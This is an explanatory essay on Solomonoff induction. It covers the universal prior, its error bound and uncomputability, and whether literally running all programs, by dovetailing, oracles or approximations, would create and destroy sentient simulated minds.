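# Does Solomonoff induction create sentient beings? The moral status of minds inside an ideal predictor

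## Solomonoff induction and moral status: the background

Solomonoff induction, published by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their continuations. Because it includes every such program, some of them simulate entire worlds, and some of those worlds presumably have inhabitants. Several writers have therefore asked whether carrying out the method exactly would create sentient beings, and whether it would be wrong to do so.

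### Programs as hypotheses

In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2021) starts with a puzzle about what comes next in the sequence 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29. Each number after the second is the sum of the two before it, so the next is 47. He then turns to a robot with a camera. The camera produces pixels, which are numbers that can be written in bits, so everything the robot has ever seen can be written as one long string of 0s and 1s. Predicting what the robot will see at sunrise tomorrow then means predicting how the string continues. It is less clear whether every real prediction problem can be put in this form. The philosopher Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes the idea that they all can as a hope.

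In this setting, a hypothesis about the world is a program that prints the string. The hypothesis that the sun rises every day is a program that prints 1s forever. A theory of physics would be a longer program that works out how matter moves and then prints what the camera would record. Programs can also represent theories that involve chance. Troiani and Murfet (2026) point out in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that some inputs consist of code followed by extra bits, which the code treats as random numbers to sample from.

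Solomonoff induction runs its programs on a universal machine, a computer that can run any program given to it as input. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines such a machine by its ability to emulate others. For every other machine, there is some prefix that, when placed before an input, makes the universal machine print exactly what the other machine would have printed. The usual version reads its input and writes its output in one direction and cannot go back to erase, so its output can only grow, as a record of observations does.

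### Weighing the programs

Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A one-bit program weighs 1/2, a ten-bit program weighs 1/1024, and each extra bit halves the weight. A program's weight is the probability that fair coin tosses, used as the machine's input, would spell it out.

To work as probabilities, the weights must add up to no more than 1. Without a further rule, the strings 0 and 1 would get 1/2 each, and the string 01 would bring the total to 1.25. The standard remedy is to require that no valid program be the beginning of another. In Yudkowsky's example, if 0111 is a valid program, then 01110 cannot be. A run of coin tosses can then begin with at most one valid program, so the programs' probabilities add up to no more than 1.

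With the weights in place, the universal prior M gives a number to every finite string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p, and "minimal" means that the machine has read exactly p when it prints the last bit of x. This condition keeps the sum from counting the same program repeatedly with unused bits added to the end. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) equivalently describes M(x) as the probability that the machine, fed random bits, prints something that starts with x. M(x) is high if a short program prints x, and higher still if many do.

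The predicted probability that the bit b follows x is M(xb)/M(x), which is the weight of the programs that print x and then b, divided by the weight of all the programs that print x.

Suppose, unrealistically, that the machine had only three valid programs.

| Program | Code | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 010101… (alternates for ever) |
| B | 10 | 1/4 | 0100… |
| C | 110 | 1/8 | 01011… |

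The data so far are 010. All three programs' outputs begin with 010, so M(010) is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8, or 7/8. Programs A and C print a 1 next and B prints a 0, so M(0101) is 5/8 and the probability that the next bit is 1 is 5/7. Counting the eight possible three-bit inputs gives the same answer. Four start with A's code, two start with B's, one is C's code, and the last, 111, does nothing. Seven inputs print 010, and five of those seven then print 1.

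If a 1 arrives, the data permanently eliminate B. A and C keep their weights, and the chance that the next bit is 0 becomes 1/2 divided by 5/8, which is 4/5. But by then B has already run as far as its fourth bit, because that bit was part of the forecast.

The real M sums over infinitely many programs, and some of them print x and then nothing more. The probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can therefore add up to less than 1. Neth mentions two ways to handle this. We can rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, or interpret the shortfall as the probability that the sequence ends after x.

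### A bound on total error

Solomonoff induction's main appeal is a theorem that limits how much worse it can do than any computable predictor. Performance is usually measured by log loss, which for each bit is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 1 if it was 1/2, and 2 if it was 1/4. As stated in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026), the theorem is that Solomonoff induction's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the predictor's length in bits when written as a program for the universal machine.

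The proof uses the fact that the sum M includes the rival with weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the rival's length. So M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that the rival gives to x. Taking base-2 logarithms shows that M's loss on x is at most ℓ bits more than the rival's.

The same arithmetic applies to the toy machine. Suppose the data come from program C, which is three bits long. The first three bits of data add no loss, because all the programs output the same values there. The fourth bit, forecast with probability 5/7, adds about 0.49, and the fifth, forecast with probability only 1/5, adds about 2.32. After that, C is the only program still consistent with the data, so the total loss stays at 2.81.

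Yudkowsky gives a larger example, in which a baby's inborn wiring is treated as a 75-megabyte program. The baby starts with much more knowledge than the inductor, but the inductor's total surprise can exceed the baby's by at most 75 megabytes, and a camera supplies that much data quickly. Yudkowsky thinks that after one second of video, the inductor would predict the vast majority of pixels in the next frame at least as well as the baby.

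Solomonoff proved an early version of the guarantee in 1978, for squared errors, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats it as the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The guarantee limits the total error but not how late the errors can occur. Hutter shows how loose it can be with a sequence that repeats a single picture that takes about a million bits to describe. The bound allows nearly a million errors, but M makes only a handful once it has seen the picture. Proving this requires a different theorem.

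### No algorithm, and no single machine

No algorithm computes M. A program that has printed x may print another bit a million years later, or never, and no general procedure can determine which. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) attributes the difficulty to the possibility that a program never halts. Running more programs for longer raises an estimate of M(x) towards its true value, but there is never a way to tell how large the remaining error is.

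M also depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Neth's example is a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, "print 0 for ever" is shorter than "print ten 0s, then 1s", so M predicts that the next bit is probably 0. A machine that Neth calls "gruesome" has the second pattern built in as a basic operation, which reverses the prediction. Young notes that a bad enough choice of machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large.

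Defenders usually argue that the choice of machine matters little in the long run. Any universal machine can emulate any other with a prefix of fixed length, so switching machines changes M by at most a fixed factor, and the forecasts almost surely converge as data accumulate. For the same reason, switching machines changes the weights but removes no computation from the list. Yudkowsky adds a calculation in which someone rigs a machine so that a one-bit program always forecasts a 1 with 99 per cent confidence, while a sensible rule that learns from frequencies takes 200 bits. On data that are half 0s and half 1s, the rigged program loses a little over two bits of relative weight per item, so the sensible rule overtakes it within about a hundred items. Keeping the rigged program ahead for longer would require a machine on which every sensible rule takes billions of bits to write down, and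 the rigging would then be obvious.

That seems right about flagrant cases. But it relies on a judgment about which machines are reasonable, and Yudkowsky more or less concedes that the mathematics doesn't supply one. Hutter allows that predictions on short sequences can be arbitrary, and the suggested remedy is to feed in all existing scientific knowledge first.

Neth also argues that convergence holds for M itself but doesn't carry over to any computable substitute. Given any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence that defeats it by working out its forecast at each step and writing down the opposite bit, an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Every computable substitute for M therefore gives probability zero to some pattern that M could learn. If two substitutes give probability zero to different patterns, they may never agree, however much evidence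 they share.

### Why people admire it anyway

Although Solomonoff induction is uncomputable and has an arbitrary component, it is appealing as an ideal partly because it combines two old maxims that seem to conflict. Occam's razor recommends the simplest explanation that fits, while a principle credited to Epicurus recommends keeping every explanation that fits. M includes every explanation that fits and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

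Solomonoff induction also deals with some puzzles that trouble ordinary statistics. Hutter discusses the claim that all ravens are black. If every possible proportion of black ravens is equally likely at the start, and n observed ravens are all black, then the probability that the next k will all be black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). This approaches zero as k grows, so no number of black ravens supports the general law. M avoids this problem because a short program prints "black" forever and has a positive weight from the start. No one has to think of the right hypothesis in advance, since the sum already includes every computable hypothesis.

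In 1997 Solomonoff called the idea a "gold standard" for induction, and Hutter thinks practitioners should aim at it even though they can only approximate it crudely. Yudkowsky argues for studying it by comparing it with chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in the 1830s that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play it perfectly given unlimited computing power. No machine beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon already knew what the task was. On this view, Solomonoff did the same for learning from evidence. A commenter on the dialogue, gjm, thought the comparison too generous, because searching every line of play in chess is a finite job and a crude version of Shannon's program could run on the hardware of the day, whereas Solomonoff's method needs infinite computation. This is a fair objection to the method as a practical tool, but the method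 can still serve as a definition of ideal prediction.

### Sentience, moral patients and functionalism

The word "sentience" has two common meanings. *Animal sentience*, a review of the disputes over fish and invertebrates, distinguishes the capacity for any subjective experience from the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The second, narrower meaning bears more directly on harm. There is no broad consensus on a definition, as *Engineering Sentience* (2025) notes in its opening.

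A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas kicking a parked car wrongs at most its owner. Calling a being a moral patient leaves open how much its interests count and what rights it has. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), for instance, argues that certain systems are candidates for direct moral consideration but does not claim that they have full moral status.

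Philosophers disagree about which beings have moral status. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Jonathan Birch agrees with Jeremy Bentham that anything able to feel pleasure or pain deserves moral concern, whether or not it can reason or talk. Others doubt that moral status requires sentience. *Artificial Persons* (2026) surveys proposals that base moral status on agency, complex preferences and goals, or relationships with others.

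Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. On this view, if a brain is conscious because of the computation it performs, a silicon chip or a machine made of gears that performed the same computation would be conscious too. The view is contested. It is also only about consciousness, so someone who accepts it still has to ask whether a given computation includes anything that feels good or bad.

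## The argument that a literal inductor would create minds

A literal inductor is a hypothetical process that produces Solomonoff's predictions by running the programs themselves. The argument against running one has five premises:

1. A literal inductor runs every program.
2. Some programs compute minds in full detail.
3. Computing such a mind creates a sentient being.
4. These beings add to what exists, and they count morally.
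5. Many of them suffer, or cease to exist when the inductor drops their program.

The conclusion is that running a literal inductor would be gravely objectionable.

The inductor has to run every program because M is a sum over all programs that print the data, and the direct way to find out what a program prints is to run it. This includes programs that turn out to be wrong, such as program B in the toy example.

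People who admire Solomonoff induction often rely on something close to the premise that some programs compute minds. For example, the error bound covers Yudkowsky's baby only because M's sum includes the baby's inborn wiring as a program. Anyone who accepts this example seemingly must also accept that a literal inductor would at some point run a baby's brain. Physics gives another reason to accept the premise, since a program that computed a world like ours in enough detail would also compute the brains in it.

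Computational functionalism implies that a simulated brain of this kind would be conscious, and presumably able to feel pain. The fourth premise adds that running the program creates a being who would not otherwise have existed, and that this being is a moral patient. A program that reproduced human history would also reproduce its suffering, including famines and toothaches. Many inhabited programs would also stop contributing to the inductor's predictions once they printed a wrong bit.

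### How the argument developed

The idea of one program that runs every computable universe came before any moral worry about it. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagined a Great Programmer who runs such a program on a Big Computer. A computable universe, in this sense, moves in discrete time steps, and a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. The Great Programmer's program lists all possible programs in order and dovetails them, giving each a few steps in turn. The first program gets every second step, the next gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so the tenth gets one step in 1,024. Every moment of every computable universe is eventually computed. The inhabitants live on their own local time and can't tell how long the computer takes between moments.

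A program that runs every computable universe would be short. It would usually be far shorter than a program for just one of them, because most individual universes are too irregular to compress. Schmidhuber wrote that life would appear in some of the universes and that the Great Programmer need not be clever enough to recognise it. Someone could therefore run the program and create living things without knowing it. Schmidhuber didn't discuss in the paper whether this would be wrong, but he came close to the premise that computing a mind creates one. He wrote that resurrecting a person would only take recording the details of their brain and running them on a large enough computer.

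The moral worry came from thinking about AI systems that predict people. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky noted that early astronomers predicted the planets with epicycles that looked little like the real solar system, and that much greater accuracy came from models that tracked each planet's position from moment to moment. An AI built to predict people very accurately might likewise end up with simulations detailed enough to be people. A good model of Yudkowsky, asked who it was, would answer that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and that it seemed to have subjective experiences, for much the same reasons as the original. Such an AI might consider trillions of these models, "who die when they are disproven". Yudkowsky thought that anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this.

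Cannell's *Dreams of AIXI* (2010) linked simulated people to Solomonoff induction. AIXI is an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Cannell wrote that running it on an infinite computer would have the side effect of "actually creating all such universes", meaning those whose programs correctly predict the observations so far. That is a smaller collection than Schmidhuber's, although a literal inductor would have to run every other program at least until it made a wrong prediction. Cannell expected the simulations to have conscious inhabitants and argued that powerful intelligences will run so many simulations that we almost certainly live in one, but drew no moral conclusion. In a reply, Mitchell Porter denied that simulating a thing creates it.

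Alex Altair stated the argument most directly in the 2012 LessWrong post *Computation Hazards*. A computation hazard is a large negative consequence that could arise merely from vast amounts of computation. Altair reasoned that large computations tend to run many different algorithms, some of which describe people precisely enough to be conscious and to suffer. "Taken literally, Solomonoff induction runs all algorithms", Altair wrote, so it produces every possible computation hazard. Anyone building an approximation would therefore need to work out in advance which algorithms were hazardous. Altair credited Yudkowsky with the first mention of suffering simulations, but a commenter found the idea earlier in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where a character risks ending up in "a million million simulations of human nature".

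In *SI murders people. a lot*, Max Kaye (2020) started from an argument common on LessWrong. A human mind can solve problems and make predictions, and a program can represent a human mind, so the inductor should never need a program longer than a capable mind. Kaye argued that the inductor would then run minds and end them as it searched for something better. Simpler minds should be more common among the programs, and Kaye thought babies' minds would be simpler than adults' because their brains are more generic and so easier to specify.

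Kaye openly assumes that programs can be minds, that turning one off kills it, and that killing any mind, human or not, is murder. The conclusion follows quickly from these assumptions, and most of a critic's objections would be to them. Kaye did not expect anything like this to happen, and presented it as a problem for people who admire Solomonoff induction.

### Mindcrime

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "mindcrime" for moral harm done inside a system's own thinking, for instance to conscious beings it simulates. *Malignant AI failure mode* summarises Bostrom's classification, in which mindcrime is one of three ways a project to build superintelligence could end in catastrophe. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* discusses a book by Rourke that uses the term more broadly, for any abuse, exploitation or suffering of digital minds, including digital copies of human brains.

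Arbital's *Mindcrime*, a reference page by Yudkowsky, describes four ways a system might come to contain minds. It might model the humans around it so closely that the models are people. It might model alien civilisations, perhaps because it suspects that one of them is simulating it. Some of its parts might be conscious, if the most efficient design for a routine job such as allocating memory were an agent that reflects on itself. Or it might run conscious versions of itself while deciding how to change its design.

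The page lists Solomonoff induction under models of humans, as an "unrealistic example", because it involves running many possible simulations of the environment and seeing which ones match reality. That placement understates the case. The page's four headings give reasons why a system might end up running a mind, but a literal inductor would run humans, aliens and self-aware memory allocators without any such reason, because their programs are on the list of programs it runs.

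### All programs, or accurate models of particular people

These writers make two claims that are easy to confuse, and Altair's post contains both. The first is that a process that runs all programs will run the ones with minds in them, whatever it is trying to predict. Given Yudkowsky's number puzzle, a literal inductor would run entire inhabited worlds to arrive at 47.

The other claim is that a predictor may simulate minds in order to be accurate. In Altair's example, a predictor is asked what a certain engineer will do with a contract, and the easiest way to answer may be to simulate the engineer's mind. The simulated engineer could suffer, and would probably die once the predictor gave its answer. The predictor runs a mind because the question is about a person, so the claim applies even if it doesn't run every program. It might also run many possible versions of each person, so the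 number of simulated people isn't limited by the number of people in the world.

An objection to one of these claims often does not apply to the other. On Arbital, Yudkowsky allows that an advanced AI might never simulate any specific human, because it could work with a probability distribution over the many ways a person might be. He doubts that this would avoid creating minds, since an abstract model could still contain enough of a person to be conscious. Even if it did avoid creating them in an engineered AI, it would not in the literal inductor, which runs the inefficient programs along with the efficient ones.

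In the comments on Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a sophisticated system could have preferences about its own reasoning and avoid thinking in ways that people would dislike. A literal inductor cannot do this, because if it left out the programs that contain people, it would no longer be calculating M.

Limits on computing power count mainly against the claim about exhaustive search. One commenter on *Computation Hazards* argued that a computer made from the whole solar system, using all the Sun's energy, would not get far enough through the search to simulate anything sentient for a significant time. The commenter also objected to another of Altair's examples, a test program that tries every strategy in a game whose rules can encode any computation. The commenter's reason was that such games need boards of unlimited size, and the machines that fit on an ordinary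 chess or Go board are trivial.

Altair was unsure of the arithmetic but agreed that running most algorithms "is not realistic", and described that part of the post as "mostly just for philosophical interest, and completeness". The commenter thought that only deliberate, directed simulations were worth discussing. That may be right for anyone deciding what to build, but the argument about the literal inductor concerns what would follow if something did run every program, so Altair's concession doesn't refute it.

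### What remains if a premise fails

Even if none of the simulated beings suffered and the inductor never dropped a program, it would create an enormous number of moral patients, and whoever switched it on would not have known what their lives would be like. This would be much less clearly objectionable. A commenter on Altair's post argued that there is no point in preventing accidental people in general, and we should prevent the suffering ones and encourage the happy ones. Another commenter doubted that happy people would be as common as suffering ones.

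Suffering and early death can also occur separately. Schmidhuber's dovetailing program never abandons a universe, so Kaye's charge of murder wouldn't apply to it, although all the pain would remain. The conscious subsystems that Arbital describes might be unable to feel pleasure or pain but still die when the system replaced them. Yudkowsky considers that a less severe catastrophe, but one that many people would still want to avoid.

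If the beings would exist whether or not anyone ran their programs, the inductor might contain a great deal of suffering without adding any. One commenter on *Computation Hazards* compared simulation to looking through a window, which would mean that leaving the machine off spares nobody. Someone could also accept that running the programs creates the beings but deny that sentience is enough for moral status. If moral status also requires agency or complex goals, the argument would still apply to simulated humans, though not to the simplest minds.

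If computing a mind does not create a sentient being, the inductor contains only detailed descriptions of pain that nobody feels. The argument would then support only a conclusion about risk, and only for people who think simulated minds might feel something.

The premise that some programs compute minds in full detail is stronger than necessary, because a partial or simplified mind might be sentient too. A commenter on Altair's post suggested that almost every system has some sentience, with some algorithms producing less in a thousand years than a human does in a microsecond. On that view, almost every program the inductor runs would create some sentience, mostly in tiny amounts. But if no program can compute a mind even roughly, the argument fails, and so does Yudkowsky's worry about an AI's models of people.

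The argument requires only that the inductor run some of the programs that contain minds. Altair suggested that an enormous random sample of algorithms might be enough, depending on how common the hazardous ones are, and mentioned evolutionary programs, which try algorithms blindly and judge them by their results. If a process could reach Solomonoff's predictions without running any programs, the argument would no longer apply to Solomonoff induction as such, although it would still apply to anyone who chose to run them. The word "run" is also a problem. As another commenter told Altair, Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so strictly speaking it isn't a computation, and no real machine could get through most of an infinite list of programs.

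## What would it mean to run Solomonoff induction?

Running Solomonoff induction could mean evaluating the function M, consulting a halting oracle about it (an imagined device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops), or having an ordinary computer work through the programs a few steps at a time. The truth of the premise that a literal inductor runs every program depends on which of these is meant.

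### The function M

M is a function that pairs each finite string with a number. Like the square root function, it doesn't carry out any steps. Its formula is a sum over programs, but a sum can have a value without anyone adding up its terms. For example, the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1, even though nobody has added up all its terms. Likewise, M(010) on the toy machine is 7/8 whether or not anyone builds the machine.

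The formula doesn't even have to mention programs. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, compared the sum over programs with a definition due to the mathematician Leonid Levin, which is a weighted mixture of probability rules:

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

Each ν is a rule that gives every string a number, much as a theory of the weather gives a probability to every sequence of wet and dry days. The list contains every such rule whose values some algorithm can approach from below, including rules whose probabilities add up to less than 1, as M's do. The weights are positive and add up to no more than 1. Mathematicians already knew that functions given by the two definitions stay within constant factors of each other. Wood and colleagues proved that the definitions give exactly the same set of functions, apart from a technicality about the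 empty string.

One half of the proof groups programs by prefix. Every working program for a universal machine consists of a prefix that picks out a particular machine, followed by an input for that machine. All the programs with a given prefix of k bits share the factor 2^(−k), which becomes the weight w. The remaining factor is the probability that the chosen machine, fed random bits, prints something that starts with x, and this gives a rule ν. The other half of the proof starts from the weights and builds a universal machine whose prefixes have suitable lengths.

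The sum over programs and the mixture define the same function, but someone who used these definitions to count the programs an inductor runs would get a different answer from each. For example, one machine on the list copies its input. The sum has a separate program for each string this machine can copy, so there are 1,024 for the ten-bit strings alone. The mixture replaces them all with a single rule, that of a fair coin, which gives each string of n bits the probability 1/2^n.

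Both versions are in use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning, defines Solomonoff's prior directly as a mixture. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) writes that the random inputs need not come from fair coin tosses, since many other computable sources of randomness would yield the same set of functions. Sterkenburg takes this as a reason to doubt that M succeeds because it favours short programs. It is also a reason not to treat "runs every program" as a property of M.

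The mixture still involves computation. A rule is on the list only if some algorithm approaches its values, and the obvious way to work out the mixture is to run those algorithms, some of which would compute worlds with people in them. So, given the equivalence, any running of the programs would happen in the procedure someone uses to find M's values.

Neth considers a defender who adopts Solomonoff's prior, M, as their degrees of belief and treats computable approximations merely as tools for reporting it. This defender would have Solomonoff's opinions without running programs or doing anything else to find M's values. Neth doubts that this is possible, because it is plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior.

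### A machine with a halting oracle

To find out whether M(x) is greater than some fraction q, we could write a search program that runs all programs in parallel, adds up the weights of those that print x, and stops if the total passes q. It stops if M(x) is greater than q and otherwise runs forever. A machine with a halting oracle doesn't have to run the search program. It writes out the program's code and submits it to the oracle, which returns yes if the program would stop and no if it wouldn't. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a classification in which "Is M(x) greater than q?" is the same type of question as "Does this program stop?"

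Each further question halves the interval that contains M(x). On the toy machine, if we asked whether M(010) is more than 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, the oracle would answer yes, yes and no, so M(010) is more than 3/4 and at most 7/8. Twenty questions locate M(x) to within about a millionth. If we do the same for M(x1) and divide the result by M(x), we get the probability that the next bit is 1, to whatever precision we like.

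The machine never runs any of the programs whose weights it is finding. The definition of an oracle leaves open whether the oracle runs them, because it specifies only the answer to each question. An oracle can't be an ordinary computer, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers every halting question. It might be a hypercomputer that completes infinitely many steps in a finite time and then reports whether the program stopped. Yudkowsky defines a hypercomputer more modestly, as an ideal computer that runs any finite computation immediately. That ability alone wouldn't be enough, since a program that never stops is not a finite computation.

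If the oracle is a hypercomputer of the stronger sort, consulting it does not avoid creating minds. The search program runs every program, and it never stops when the true answer is no. To learn that it never stops by running it, the hypercomputer would have to run every program on the list forever. But the oracle might instead be an infinite stored table of answers, or a brute law of nature in some other universe that lights a lamp when the answer is yes.

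We can tell that "print 0 for ever" never stops just by reading it. This counts against the argument that an oracle must run programs to get its answers, because only running a program could make it true that the program stops. Reasoning can't settle every case, since a machine that searched for proofs and always found one would be an algorithm for the halting problem, which can't exist. So an oracle can't be an ordinary reasoner, but it doesn't follow that it simulates the programs.

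Theorists introduced oracles to study what would follow from having the answers to certain questions, so they had no need to say where the answers came from. Anyone who thinks the oracle machine would create minds, or that it would be harmless, has added an assumption about what is inside the oracle.

A single halting oracle isn't always enough. A stricter version of the sum leaves out programs that eventually stop printing bits. A program belongs in this sum only if, for every n, it eventually prints n bits, and each n raises a separate halting question. Leike and Hutter proved that, for some universal machines, the stricter sum can't be computed even with a halting oracle. It requires a stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about machines that have halting oracles themselves. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), has a chapter on these levels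 of uncomputability.

### Approaching M from below

An ordinary computer can approximate M(x). In Leike and Hutter's description, the computer runs all programs in parallel and adds a program's weight to a running total whenever that program finishes printing x. The total rises towards M(x) and never exceeds it.

We can stop at any time and take the current total, but we can't know how far off it is, as the toy machine shows. Suppose that programs A, B and C have all printed 010, so the total is 7/8, which is exactly right. The input 111 has printed nothing, and we know it never will because we made up the machine. Someone watching the computer knows only that it has printed nothing so far. If it printed 010 tomorrow, the total would rise to 1, so the watcher can say only that M(010) is between 7/8 and 1, and waiting longer won't narrow that range. A real universal machine has infinitely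 many programs that, like 111, never print anything.

Forecasts are harder still, because a forecast is M(x1) divided by M(x), and both estimates keep rising. The table shows one possible order of events on the toy machine, where the correct forecast after 010 is 5/7, or about 0.71.

| What has just happened | Estimate of M(010) | Estimate of M(0101) | Forecast of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has printed 0101 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
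| B has printed 010 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| C has printed 010 | 7/8 | 1/2 | 0.57 |
| C has printed 0101 | 7/8 | 5/8 | 0.71 |

The forecast overshoots, falls past the correct value and comes back up. It is further off in the third row than in the second, although the computer has done more work.

Leike and Hutter's exact results match this picture. They classify M(x) as not computable but lower semicomputable, which means that some algorithm approaches it from below. The forecasts are only limit computable, which means that some algorithm produces estimates that converge to the right value. No algorithm can approach all the forecasts steadily from below, or all of them steadily from above. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains that, for limit-computable probabilities in general, there is no guarantee at any finite step that the estimate is close, or even any indication of whether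 it is too high or too low.

Sterkenburg has a short proof that no algorithm can approach the forecasts from below. Suppose one could. We feed the predictor a run of 1s and keep raising the lower estimates of its forecasts until one of them gives another 1 a probability above a half. This must eventually happen, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence. We then write a 0 instead, go back to writing 1s until it happens again, write another 0, and so on. This procedure computes the resulting sequence. Yet the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability above a half infinitely often, so it never learns the sequence, which contradicts the guarantee that it learns every computable one.

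Something must also determine when an estimate is good enough to stop computing, because the predictor has to output a prediction before the next bit arrives. Sterkenburg argues that if a computable rule determines this, the resulting predictor is computable and so can't be universal. If no computable rule does, it is hard to see in what sense the method could be carried out.

The moral argument still applies to a predictor that falls short of M in this way. A predictor could run all programs of up to N bits for N steps before forecasting the Nth bit. Because it is computable, its forecasts would differ from Solomonoff's, but it would still eventually run every program if the data never ended.

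### Two schedules

A computer with finitely many processors cannot run infinitely many programs in parallel, so it has to dovetail them, and it can divide its steps among them in more than one way.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, gjm describes an equal schedule, which at stage N runs every program of up to N bits for up to N steps. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) describes a weighted schedule called FAST, adapted from a search method by Levin. In phase i, each program of length l ≤ i gets 2^(i−l) steps. Each extra bit halves a program's share of the time, just as it halves the program's weight in M.

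At stage 20, the equal schedule runs each valid program of up to 20 bits for 20 steps, and there can be about a million such programs. In phase 20, the weighted schedule gives a one-bit program 524,288 steps, a ten-bit program 1,024 steps and a twenty-bit program one step. The whole phase takes at most 2^20 steps, about a million, because the weights of the valid programs sum to at most 1.

The difference is greatest for programs that are short but slow. Suppose a ten-bit program needs a million steps to print its first bit. The weighted schedule reaches that point in phase 30, after about two billion steps in total. The equal schedule reaches it only at stage one million, when it is also running programs a million bits long. The number of those programs could have about 300,000 digits.

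So the choice of schedule makes an enormous difference to how soon a program with a mind in it makes progress. Under either schedule, though, every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, and the total weight of the programs that have printed x tends to M(x). For the weighted schedule, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* adds that no computable function gives, for each x, a phase by which the total has reached M(x).

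### Resuming and restarting

The program that runs all universes in Schmidhuber's 1997 paper resumes each program where it left off, so it needs enough memory to hold the paused state of every program it has started. FAST instead restarts its programs in every phase. Phase i repeats the work of phase i−1 and then continues each program to about twice as many steps. The repetition adds little computation, because all the phases up to i together take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps, twice the limit for phase i alone.

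*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) relies on the fact that, under this design, a program that prints x in one phase prints it again in every later phase. The program also repeats everything else it computes. If its first billion steps include a person eating breakfast, a restarting process computes that breakfast again in every later phase, without end, while a resuming process computes it once.

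The two designs give the same estimates of M(x), as long as the restarting process counts each program only once. For any inhabitants, though, the designs differ considerably. A resumed world continues after each pause, while a restarted world breaks off when the phase ends and starts again from the beginning in the next. Whether computing the same life a hundred times is worse than computing it once depends on how copies count morally, and the definition of M does not determine how many times a life is computed.

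### Dropping programs

The process can also save computation by stopping programs early. It can delete a program that prints a wrong bit without affecting the estimate. It can even suspend a program that has printed x and the bit after it, because the program's further output isn't needed until new data arrive.

Sterkenburg notes that a predictor drops out of the mixture if it gave probability zero to what actually happened. Its term in the mixture is then zero, but its program can keep running. An inductor that kept every program running would make the same predictions, though it would waste a lot of computation, so Kaye's charge of murder applies only to inductors that stop the programs they rule out.

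Even the thriftiest design continues every computation on the list forever in some program, including any that create minds. It deletes a program that prints a wrong bit, so a program that did this before computing a world would never reach the world. But a universal machine can emulate any other, so for every program there is a somewhat longer one that carries out the same computation and prints nothing. Although this silent program contributes nothing to M, the process can never delete it, because it has made no mistake and no general test would show that it will stay silent.

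A cleverer process could detect some silent programs by inspecting their code, as we can with "print 0 for ever", and skip them, but no algorithm can detect them all. A builder could also deliberately skip silent programs that contain people without changing M(x), but this would require a reliable way to tell both that a program is silent and that it contains people.

### Must an approximation run the programs?

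A literal inductor, by definition, produces its predictions by running the programs, so for a dovetailing process the first premise is close to true by stipulation. The premise would be more interesting if there were no other way to approach M, but at least one other method looks different. A machine could go through all possible proofs in order of length, check each one, and add a program's weight to the total when it finds a proof that the program prints x. Every true statement of the form "this program prints x within n steps" has at least one proof, which writes out the n steps, so the total would rise to M(x), just as it does under dovetailing.

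Many of these proofs would be much shorter than the runs they are about. But an exhaustive list of proofs also includes long ones, so the machine would eventually write out a step-by-step record of every finite stretch of every computation. Whether writing these records counts as running the programs depends on what it takes for a physical process to carry out a computation. Proof search weakens the claim that only a literal inductor could approach M, but it probably can't be relied on to reach Solomonoff's predictions without creating sentient beings.

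### The objection that it isn't a computation

One objection to Altair is that Solomonoff induction isn't strictly a computation. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, acgt made a stronger objection, that the method requires something logically impossible. gjm replied that truly infinite computation would be enough, but added that in a world where such computation was possible, we would want the inductor to consider explanations that also needed infinite computation, and the original problem would return.

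The objection is correct about M but doesn't apply to dovetailing, which is an ordinary computation that approaches M without ever reaching it. The controlling program is short, and a desktop computer could carry out each of its steps. If computing a mind creates someone, it does so when the machine runs the relevant steps, even if the running total has not yet converged.

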